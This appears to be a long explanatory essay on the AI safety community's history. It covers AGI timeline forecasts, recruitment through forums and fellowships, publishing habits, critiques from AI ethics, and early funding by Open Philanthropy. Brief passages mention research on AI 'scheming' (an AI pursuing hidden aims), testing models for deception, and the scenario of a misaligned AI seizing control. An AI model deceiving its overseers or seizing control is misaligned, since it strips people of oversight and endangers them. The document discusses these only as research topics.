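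All three were well-informed insiders writing only about three years later. Ord's list fits parts of both accounts, because six of the eight dates were within 18 years but almost nobody expected AGI within the time it takes to finish a doctorate. The list covers only eight people at one institute, so it does not show what people in California expected.

Secrecy makes the history even harder to recover. A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* described a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared outsiders would see that AI was important and overlook the danger. If others also kept such views private, the published record understates how seriously the community took short timelines.

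### Were short timelines a scam?

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who had left MIRI two years earlier, published an essay whose title called short timelines a scam. It began by describing an unnamed organisation that claimed AGI would probably arrive within 20 years and said it had to keep many of its reasons secret because they would help people build AGI. A colleague had told her that this was a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it. She did not think most people were consciously lying, but she argued that several pressures pushed estimates towards shorter dates, whether or not those dates were right.

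The first pressure was money. Optimists attract more funding because a project looks more valuable if it might succeed soon. Her example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. It won €1.3 billion in funding, and many people considered it a failure by 2013.

In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers. Fearing the competition, American companies and the Defense Department responded with large programmes of their own. The Japanese project missed its main goals, and some American computer scientists admitted privately that colleagues had exaggerated the threat to win government support. Taylor was reminded of this when people said that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI, and that a safer group therefore had to build it first and discuss its strategy in private.

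Status and secrecy protected these claims from criticism. When the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out the limits of machine learning, prominent researchers complained that he had no solution of his own, but did not say he was wrong. Taylor argued that this rule lets critics reject one route to AGI only if they propose another. A respected person in the field had also discouraged her from writing about the technical arguments, in case getting people to think about them sped up AI.

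Scott Alexander answered that "lie" and "scam" were misleading words for honest but biased reasoning. He also thought that someone could write an equally convincing essay about biases towards long timelines. Another reader described two sources of such bias. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and other leading researchers had said publicly that AGI was far away, and many in the field feared losing funding and credibility if a hype bubble burst. Universities and think tanks had a reason to exaggerate the danger, since they sell advice about it.

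Another objection was that a person may sensibly prepare for AGI to arrive early without thinking it likely, because an early arrival would leave less time to solve the problem. A further objection was that some reasons for expecting AGI soon might be dangerous to publish, as some nuclear research was in the 1930s. As a compromise, one participant suggested that people publish their probabilities and say how much of their reasoning they were holding back, so that readers could later check the forecast even if they could not check the argument.

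### Cotra's report

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published her estimate of when "transformative AI" would arrive, and the reasoning behind it, in September 2020. She used the term for software with as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. In practice, this meant AI that would make the world economy grow by 20% to 30% a year if people used it wherever it was profitable, doubling the economy within about four years.

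Her method had three steps:

1. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using biology as a guide. One measure was the computing a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Another was all the computing done by animal brains over the course of evolution. Others started from a neural network about the size of a brain.
2. Estimate how quickly computing would become cheaper, training methods more efficient and developers' budgets larger.
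3. Find the year in which developers could afford the amount from step 1, and combine the answers according to how plausible each measure seemed.

The choice of measure makes a huge difference. Suppose the largest project can run 10²⁵ calculations this year and this number doubles every year.

| What training requires | Calculations | Years until somebody can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood | about 10²⁴ | 0 |
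| A brain-sized neural network (invented figure) | 10³¹ | 20 |
| The whole of evolution | about 10⁴¹ | 53 |

Cotra's median was about 2050 until August 2022, when she moved it to about 2040. By early 2025 she expected AI to be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs within six to eight years. That is an easier milestone than the one in her report, so her timelines shortened somewhat less than the dates suggest.

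Yudkowsky had attacked the method in 2021, because he thought the amount of computing used by biology was a poor guide to how much an artificial system would need. In 2025 he summed up his answer to Cotra as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that, if pressed, he would say her date was too late.

Cotra's defenders made two good points. Matthew Barnett, an economic forecaster, still thought a median of about 2050 was reasonable for an economic change as extreme as the one she had defined, and his own median was around 2045. Her report had also predicted training runs costing $1 billion in 2025. Two years after it came out, a group of "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, expected the largest run of 2024 to cost only $35 million, which was far too low.

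Yudkowsky also argued in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's staff had been earnest people who failed to protect their beliefs from the influence of funders and friends, and ended up with timelines that were too long. Several people who knew the organisation replied that its staff had held a wide range of views, and that many had expected AGI sooner than Cotra's report forecast.

Taylor and Yudkowsky had both worked at MIRI, and they blamed similar incentives for opposite errors. Each could be right about different people, because a company looking for investors gains from promising AGI soon, while a foundation that wants academics to take it seriously gains from sounding moderate.

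Later progress in AI has weakened some of this criticism. The researchers who in 2017 expected AGI within five years were wrong about the date, though MacAskill credits them with seeing early how far scaling would go. Taylor relied on Marcus's doubts about machine learning, which now look much weaker. One participant in the 2019 discussion admitted six years later to having been "way too bearish", and said that the people promoting AI had been right that others underrated it.

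Despite this, Taylor could still be right about incentives, since a forecaster with a financial interest in short timelines can also turn out to be roughly right. Private forecasts are a better test of whether incentives mattered, because people had nothing to gain from them. Ord's colleagues drew their curves privately, and most still put AGI in the 2030s. That counts against the idea that people shortened their timelines to please donors, but they could still have picked up their beliefs from one another.

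### Ten opinions or two?

Deference means forming a view by trusting someone better informed. Garfinkel thought this was reasonable for people who knew little about AI or had not spent long on the arguments. But in a small community, deference can make a belief look much better supported than it is.

Suppose a visitor to a conference thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AGI will arrive within ten years, and then hears ten people say that it will. If each of them had studied the question independently, and was twice as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, each opinion should double the visitor's odds. Ten opinions would raise the odds to 256 to 1, or more than 99%. But if eight of the ten are relying on the other two, the visitor has heard only two independent opinions, and the odds should rise only to 1 to 1, or 50%. If those two also relied on the same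 unpublished document, even 50% is too high.

Daniel remembered seeing something like this around 2016 and 2017, when people pored over brief, cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from some supposed authority. At one point they were excited that "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although nobody around him seemed sure who those people were or how short their timelines were. He thought he and the others would have learned more from an online course in machine learning.

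One reader of Garfinkel's 2022 essay suggested deferring to Yudkowsky about which ideas were worth examining, but not about how likely they were to be true. Garfinkel later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defend it more explicitly.

### Seventeen interviews

For *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), Euan McLean interviewed 17 people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024, asking them to answer from their own understanding as far as possible rather than defer to others. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, when it would arrive, and whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe. He also asked what the community could do to prevent one and what mistakes the community had made. He defined human-level AI as a system that can do roughly all economically valuable mental work more cheaply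 than a person.

Seven thought the first such system would resemble the language models of the time with some additions, and four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, recalled that people had once expected the first general AI to resemble AlphaGo, and wondered whether they were now making the same mistake with language models. He thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and that it would be "pretty weird" if it took more than a hundred, but he doubted that exact numbers would be much use.

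The answers on danger were just as varied. Seven at least partly accepted the standard story in which a misaligned AI seizes control, and two rejected it. Alex Turner thought an AI might take over only because a person told it to. Nora Belrose gave a takeover about a 1% chance and was more worried about extreme and permanent inequality, which she put at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that untrustworthy AI would destroy people's trust in banks, courts and other institutions. Many were unsure of their probabilities or thought the question unhelpful.

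Nine of the 17 interviewees thought the field had relied too much on abstract argument, and four thought its members did too little thinking for themselves. One interviewee, Ole Jorgensen, suspected that lots of people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring".

McLean found more opposition to the standard views than he had expected, and concluded that the field was more split than an outsider might think. His method probably made the field look more divided than it was, because he picked people partly for the diversity of their opinions. But he also missed some of the strongest disagreements, because everyone he spoke to already took the existential danger at least somewhat seriously and nobody from MIRI was available.

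Opinion outside the community is divided too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and one that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Most agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Omohundro's argument about self-preservation and resources. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from experts not knowing the arguments.

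### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Insiders' timelines shortened again around the start of 2025, when Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both expected AGI within about three years. That April the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. The group considered that year plausible, and roughly the most likely single year, but did not claim to be confident. Yudkowsky thought the title would damage the community's credibility if 2027 passed uneventfully. Oliver Habryka disagreed. He thought people who expect AGI by a particular date should say so loudly, so that others can act on the warning and correct them if it proves false.

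They were less certain than the title suggested. In January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195.

Recent surveys show how much depends on whom one asks.

| Asked in | Respondents | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Published AI researchers | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
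| February 2026 | 59 attendees of a private summit on existential risk | AI could do over 90% of the jobs of 2025 better and more cheaply, including physical ones | 2033 |
| April–May 2026 | A panel of AI experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, judged by non-physical professional work | 2050 |
| April–May 2026 | Superforecasters | The same | 2047 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is the source of the 2050 and 2047 figures. Both assume that the milestone is reached before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Different definitions cannot easily explain the 17-year gap between the summit and the experts, because the summit's milestone included physical work, and several attendees said this had made their dates later. The panel's question required a majority to agree that AGI had arrived, though, which may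 have added some years.

Selection probably explains more, because people who think AGI is far away are less likely to make a career of AI safety, and so less likely to be invited to such a summit. One critic of the survey thought the guests came from a cluster that represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Even so, the attendees' estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%.

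The wider panel was too cautious about at least one kind of near-term progress. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The summit's attendees may therefore have had a better sense of how fast AI was improving at software, but a software benchmark is weak evidence about when AI could replace nurses, builders and managers.

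## How did a small social network recruit, train and publish?

Many people who work on AI safety came to it through a few websites, student groups, courses and shared offices. Researchers published through the same network, often posting results on a forum instead of sending them to a journal. The people who ran these channels therefore had a large say in who entered the field and which ideas its members discussed.

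### A newcomer's path

Lena is an invented student, but her path is typical, and people in the field have described taking most of its steps. In her first week at university, someone gives her Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She looks for others who worry about the risks it describes and finds the forum LessWrong and a student group.

Nobody selects newcomers at this stage. Anyone can open an account on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, which covers global health and animal welfare as well as AI. Readers vote posts up or down, and established users' votes count for more, so regulars have the most influence over what a newcomer sees. LessWrong was failing by 2017, when Oliver Habryka started a team to revive it. He thought the state of the site was holding the rationalist community back, the team explained when it took the name Lightcone Infrastructure. The student group's weekly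 discussions are also open to anyone, but its organisers choose whom to invite to retreats with professional researchers.

Lena then turns to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do a lot of good. Anyone can read its guides and job listings, but she has to apply to speak to an adviser, and the advisers pick the people they think they can help most. The advisers suggest a course such as AI Safety Fundamentals, in which small groups discuss set readings. Its organisers choose participants from written applications, which typically ask about applicants' backgrounds and plans.

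The next step is much more competitive. MATS, a fellowship that Stanford students started, pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about ten weeks. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026, so roughly one in 18 could get a place. Lena spends an hour or two on a general form. If she passes the first review, she may face reference checks, coding tests, a trial task and interviews, depending on the mentors she chose. Each group of mentors used to review its own applicants, but MATS introduced a central review for the summer 2026 cohort (MATS, 2026).

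Her project is unfinished when the fellowship ends, so she asks a grantmaker for six months' salary. The grantmaker judges her and her plan, and can ask her mentor about both. She works from a shared office such as Constellation in Berkeley or the London Initiative for Safe AI, where the staff decide who gets a desk. She then gets a job at an organisation whose researchers she already knows. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Alex Altair, who was vetting applicants for his research group Dovetail, said he had to check strangers from scratch, but "if it's someone I already know, it's just so much easier".

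Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes several careers that followed this pattern quite closely. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took a master's degree in machine learning, won a small grant to do safety research alongside his doctorate, paused the doctorate for MATS in 2023, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Another man joined a reading group at Harvard, met the head of Redwood Research at a retreat, did MATS with Redwood and stayed there.

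In 2023 the Coefficient Giving team that funds many of these programmes asked 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Only 2% named MATS, which was about two years old.

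The survey is good evidence that people in the field remember these programmes as important, but weaker evidence that the programmes changed what they did, because a student who joins an AI safety group may already be planning to work on it. The same problem affects MATS's figure that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in the field. MATS warns that the 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey came mostly from engaged and successful people.

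The path also suits some people better than others. MATS says it looks for talent that traditional routes might overlook, but it mainly trains researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that the programmes concentrate too heavily on research, and that even jobs outside research tend to go to former researchers. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 13 people who had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, policy and operations. They described getting into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

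### How many people came?

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum estimated in 2022 that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research. The same person estimated about 1,100 for 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and campaigning. Those estimates imply growth of about 40% a year.

The contributor found organisations with Google and an AI research tool, checked their websites, and estimated how many staff at each worked on AI safety. The 2025 lists cover 70 technical organisations and 45 others. Readers objected that this method counts only staff at organisations that describe their work as AI safety, which leaves out many university researchers and probably much of the work in China. Some of the counts are also too high. A member of a Cambridge centre listed with 25 staff thought that perhaps a quarter of its work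 was relevant, and the technical list includes one organisation twice.

Growth outside technical research looks especially exaggerated. Organisations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the 489 people on the 2025 list of non-technical staff, but the 2022 estimate for all non-technical staff was 100. Some of these organisations have certainly hired since, but the earlier count probably missed many people. The newer list also includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on the present effects of AI on society and which many people would class as AI ethics organisations. The field clearly grew fast, but estimates of the exact rate are unreliable.

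The clearest sign of growth in 2026 is the number of applications to MATS, which had risen about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer. The increase shows that more people want to work on AI safety, but it doesn't measure how many organisations can employ them.

### Why researchers did not rely on journals

Researchers gave speed as one of three main reasons for building their own channels. Hobbhahn told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is "like three years in the rest of the world". A person who expects AGI within two years may see writing up a paper for reviewers as time taken from the problem.

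Academics had also shown little interest. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most of them considered the subject "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. In 2014, a researcher who submitted a paper on the dangers of superintelligence could expect reviewers to doubt that the subject existed, while readers on a forum would know the arguments and reply within hours.

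The third reason was trust, because members wanted to discuss half-formed ideas with people who shared their background assumptions. Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team also built. But to join, even people who work on alignment professionally must win "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong.

Speed explains why safety researchers post papers online before review, but this is common across machine learning, where leading results are often old news by the time a conference publishes them. Poor reception and trust better explain why they have a separate forum with its own membership, which speed does not explain. Reception has since improved, and Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Krueger reported some less flattering explanations in 2023. When he asked researchers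 outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write machine-learning papers, or that they were too busy.

Companies have their own reasons to withhold results. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for anything unflattering. He said most of their comments concerned appearances, and that researchers avoided projects they expected the company to block. Independent nonprofits and forums gave people a way to publish without such review.

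### What the closed network cost

The clearest drawback is weaker checking. For *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Keivan Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. One person judged all ten papers, so the result is only indicative. Navaie's margin of error allows the true share of papers citing such checks to be as high as 28%, and the pilot did not compare the ten with ordinary machine-learning papers. Nine of the ten seriously discussed their limitations.

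Close-knit groups can also repeat work and follow fashions. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers. Language-processing researchers complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to the field were rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided" and blamed it on enthusiasm among grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders.

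Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI pursues hidden aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. The ape researchers wanted their animals to succeed and read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group noted that most papers on scheming came from a small, overlapping set of authors, most of whom already thought AGI might be near. The critics wanted stricter evidence because they took the danger seriously.

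The network also creates the appearance of a conflict of interest, because safety researchers share houses, friends and partners with staff at the companies they study. Transformer's sources thought people generally handled this in good faith, but outsiders can't easily tell. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's report comes from inside the network it criticises.

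The field is less closed than the account so far suggests. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, mapped co-authorship across 200 prominent safety papers from 2015 to 2025. More than 95% of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Universities were more central to it than Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepMind, although those three had produced the most papers. People who had worked at more than one kind of institution provided many of the connections. One reader pointed out that the students had based their selection on what insiders treat as the canon. Another suggested that universities might look so central partly because nonprofit fellowships borrow mentors from other institutions.

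Mathematics may offer a way into the field that depends less on personal contacts. *Math for AI safety (2026)* invites mathematicians to work on open problems and points them to a public collection of computer-checked proofs, which includes verdicts on submitted solutions. Newcomers with a valid proof don't need anyone to vouch for it. But this works only for questions already stated precisely, and many alignment questions have not been.

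### Ahmed and colleagues study the community

In a 2024 ethnography, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied how this community sustained itself. Ahmed had noticed it as a graduate student at Berkeley, and she expected its influence to grow when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began putting large sums into it in 2022. She told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she had asked her co-authors why the study would matter if the community dissolved within a year. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, but the community kept growing.

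According to a summary by CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, the study examined four areas: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasts, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforced each other. A forecast that AGI is near, for example, gives a student like Lena a reason to change career, and she may then write papers and forum posts that persuade the next student. Members also spread into companies, universities and government, so their ideas reached people who had never heard of the forums.

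Ahmed's sharpest criticism was about disclosure. She said computer science professors took grants from Bankman-Fried's foundation to buy time away from teaching, without looking into the aims behind the money. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism. She contrasted this with industries such as tobacco, where people expect researchers to declare who paid them.

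Community members responded only briefly when the paper came up on LessWrong. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and could not see its main point, and the person who had posted the paper replied that someone else had written it. A fuller answer would have had to concede a good deal, because insiders described the same features. Krueger had warned about them the year before, and Asya later presented the recruitment of students through friends, retreats and courses as a success that deserved more money and staff.

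The disagreement is partly about whether the community's beliefs are right. A study of how people come to share a belief can show that they had little chance to hear objections, but not that the belief is false. Efficient recruitment was a public service if AGI is close and dangerous, but otherwise it drew hundreds of able people into a mistake.

### Safety and ethics

Many of the people best placed to object worked in AI ethics, which studies harms that AI already does, such as biased decisions about loans or policing, and who is responsible for them. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that people who use the name "AI safety" tend to define their work by future catastrophes. They find that this usage fits badly with the simple view that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety, which would include AI ethics.

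Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the gap between AI safety and ethics research in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They took 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords, then a language model, to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. They then used co-authorship to calculate "homophily", the share of collaborations between people in the same field. Homophily would be about 50% if two groups of equal size chose partners at random, and 100% if they never worked together.

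| Collaborations | Share within the same group |
|---|---|
| All | 83.1% |
| Those involving a safety researcher | 73.5% |
| Those involving an ethics researcher | 68.2% |

Safety and ethics researchers were also further apart than expected in the wider co-authorship network. Five steps from co-author to co-author connected a safety researcher to 16.9% of ethics researchers, compared with the 21.5% that Roytburg and Miller would expect if the safety and ethics labels made no difference.

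The split looks less stark given that just over half of the 4,564 authors in the network, all with at least two papers, had written work that matched keywords from both fields. In a much-quoted finding, the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two sides, but the figure was still 53% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random. Most of the dependence on this small group therefore comes from the ordinary shape of scientific networks, in which a few people write with very many others. The study left out preprints and forum posts, so it could not cover much of the work that the safety community publishes for itself.

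In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined the content of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints. They had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both, and they classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 59 papers tried to build common ground while being open about disagreements, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more likely to attack, and safety papers were more likely to look for common ground or to coexist politely.

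A paper counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field, and a paper about a narrow technical fault would rarely have a reason to, so the 95.4% does not measure hostility. The list of shared problems is more useful. Both fields worry that nobody can see how AI systems reach their decisions, that other researchers cannot reproduce published results, and that the rules for governing AI are inadequate.

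### Gebru's criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped to show that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women, is the best-known critic from the ethics side. She and the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the same journal issue as Ahmed's study that a group of related movements inspired the race to build AGI. They call the group TESCREAL, after the movements' initials. It includes transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority.

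Torres, who spent ten years in these circles, told Hendrix that profit only partly explains what the leading AI companies do. Their founders, Torres said, wanted AGI because they thought it would bring either utopia or extinction, so a small and privileged group had chosen a future for everyone else. Meanwhile, AI was already hurting people, including the badly paid workers who label disturbing material used to train models. Critics in the ethics field add that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from these people. Gebru and Torres want developers to stop trying to build one system that does everything and instead build systems for defined tasks, which people can test properly.

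Part of this is true, since warnings about AGI did help inspire OpenAI and Anthropic. The proposal about defined tasks is also a serious one for anyone who fears AGI, because it would avoid the danger altogether.

Other parts are open to strong objections. Someone who thinks AGI may arrive within ten years can worry about it without any theory about the far future, because the people at risk are alive now. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call it an oversimplification to treat safety researchers as uniformly committed to strong longtermism, and Torres accepts that many people at the companies do not share the ideology or do not know about it. Torres also said that even the most extreme pessimists want AGI as soon as possible, but Wei Dai, for one, has long preferred to delay it.

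The charge that safety research distracts from ethics is harder to settle. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so safety has not crowded ethics out of the main conferences. But the critics mostly worry about donors' money and politicians' time, which a count of papers cannot measure.

### The Lightcone offices

Some of the harshest doubts about the network came from people who had built it. In August 2021 Habryka's team, soon to be named Lightcone, opened an office in Berkeley for people working on threats to humanity's survival. Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office, counting guests. In January 2023 the team announced that it would close the office at the end of March.

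Habryka's explanation was that the office made sense only if the community around it was roughly on track to solve the most important problems. He no longer trusted that it was. The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, had increased his doubts, and he thought its dishonesty was not very far from the community's normal behaviour. But he had written most of his list of worries in October 2022, a month before the collapse. The worries included:

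- People who feared AGI had done a substantial share of the work that brought it closer, and talking about the danger seemed to have made others race.
- Much alignment research was suspiciously hard to tell apart from capabilities research. He suspected that a large fraction of those doing it mainly wanted the subject to look respectable.
- Promising researchers told him that they thought more clearly once they had left Berkeley.
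- Influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts, including some that accused OpenAI of not taking alignment seriously, without first arguing against them in public.

He also blamed himself for giving in to pressure to keep interesting but awkward people out of the office, which he thought was probably a terrible mistake. He acknowledged that part of his gloom might be ordinary resentment that his social circle was becoming more professional.

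His colleague Ben Pace had more practical complaints. Running two sites took too much of the team's time, and people in the office had started few new projects together unless they already knew each other well. Before the closure he interviewed 16 people who worked there, including the heads of three organisations, and learned of benefits he had missed. The conversations left him more hopeful about building something similar later.

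A commenter on *Shutting down the Lightcone offices* rejected Habryka's view of the researchers. The commenter thought that most were simply trying to make progress, and that those not trying to solve alignment were usually open about it. Asya has since argued that the work of groups focused on global catastrophes has probably been very positive overall, even after subtracting the damage Bankman-Fried did. Neither Asya nor Habryka offered a calculation, and the overall effect depends largely on how much the community sped up AI, which nobody has measured.

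Lightcone kept running LessWrong and continued renovating the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it had bought before FTX collapsed. The hotel became Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and workshops.

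## Who paid for the field, and what did the money change?

AI safety research depended on a few wealthy individuals until about 2015. Open Philanthropy then became its main funder, and governments began announcing larger sums in 2023. Anthropic's shares started trading in November 2026, and its founders and staff have promised to give charities stock worth far more than the field has ever received.

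### The first donors

Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn were key funders of the early organisations, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The sums were small. MIRI took in $1.6 million in 2015 and spent slightly more. In 2016 it received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, its largest grant to that point (MIRI, 2016), shortly after one supporter, Blake Borgeson, gave $300,000. Tallinn has kept giving, and since 2020 much of his money has gone through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF).

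In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, about six times MIRI's income for that year. The institute awarded the money as research grants, and Open Philanthropy later added some of its own. Many strong academics applied, which was new for a subject that few universities took seriously. But Musk soon turned his attention and money to OpenAI. By May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, knew of no other private donor of similar size who was focused on the dangers of advanced AI.

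### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky first met MIRI's supporters in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. He described his path from sceptic to advocate in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The subject fascinated him, but he felt unqualified to judge it. Hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's arguments, so he inferred that the experts had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them. His 2012 critique, which proposed building tools instead of agents, was partly a guess at their counterargument.

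He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began meeting people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues had no interest in the problem or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, but they seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing it. In June 2014 he guessed that the silence reflected a "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year and tested the guess. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and none that he read used his own distinction between tools and agents. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced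 him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The method seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, the opposite of what he had assumed. By early 2015 he believed that no academic field had the expertise to settle the question, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

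Holden Karnofsky still doubted that the cause needed Open Philanthropy's money, because the same events that had convinced him might have convinced other donors. He resolved this doubt over 2015, as he helped to pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants, hired Daniel Dewey to map the field, and came to think that powerful AI might arrive much sooner than he had supposed.

Karnofsky's reasoning shows that AI researchers had no ready answer to Bostrom, but it doesn't show that Bostrom was right. He accepted that he might be mistaken. He was also growing closer to the people whose claims he was judging. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once given little weight to the views of some effective altruists, but now saw the movement as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a "peer group". He thought each change of mind had helped cause the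 others.

### What Open Philanthropy looked for

Open Philanthropy judged causes by three tests: how much was at stake, how neglected the problem was, and whether anyone could make progress on it. In May 2016, Karnofsky argued in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI passed all three. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought a catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, because people would take precautions, but that the stakes were high enough for even a small chance to matter.

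Karnofsky's argument for funding safety research depended heavily on how soon transformative AI might arrive. He had long thought such research was probably futile because future AI would look nothing like existing systems. That objection was weaker if transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He would still have funded the cause on a longer timeline, but would not have made it such a high priority.

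He wanted leading machine-learning researchers to take major roles, because they had little incentive to work on the problem and safety organisations employed few people with their experience. He was willing to fund groups for years based on their leadership and mission, as philanthropists had done to help other fields grow. He also wanted to avoid raising alarm, since crude press stories might lead to hasty regulation.

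MIRI met the three tests but did not fit the preferences. Nick Beckstead, the philosopher who had suggested one of Muehlhauser's arguments for Friendly AI research, led the investigation into whether to fund it. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei helped as technical advisers. All four worked on machine learning, and Olah and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

The reviewers strongly agreed that MIRI's mathematics was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of their discussion, the work they reviewed was comparable to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time to understand the work.

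Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year. It had several reasons for giving anything at all:

- It was unsure of its own verdict, since few people were qualified to judge the research. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic adviser.
- MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when almost nobody else did.
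- MIRI was unusually pessimistic about standard methods, and Open Philanthropy thought somebody should be looking for ways they could fail.
- MIRI's staff had spent a lot of time on the review.

It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had put mainstream researchers off the whole subject.

In 2016 no outside academic had reviewed MIRI's logical induction result, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. An outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety then read the work and praised it highly. Although most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical, Open Philanthropy responded by giving MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget (Open Philanthropy, 2017). In 2019 Open Philanthropy's committee for supporting effective altruist organisations recommended another grant (Open Philanthropy, *Machine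 Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

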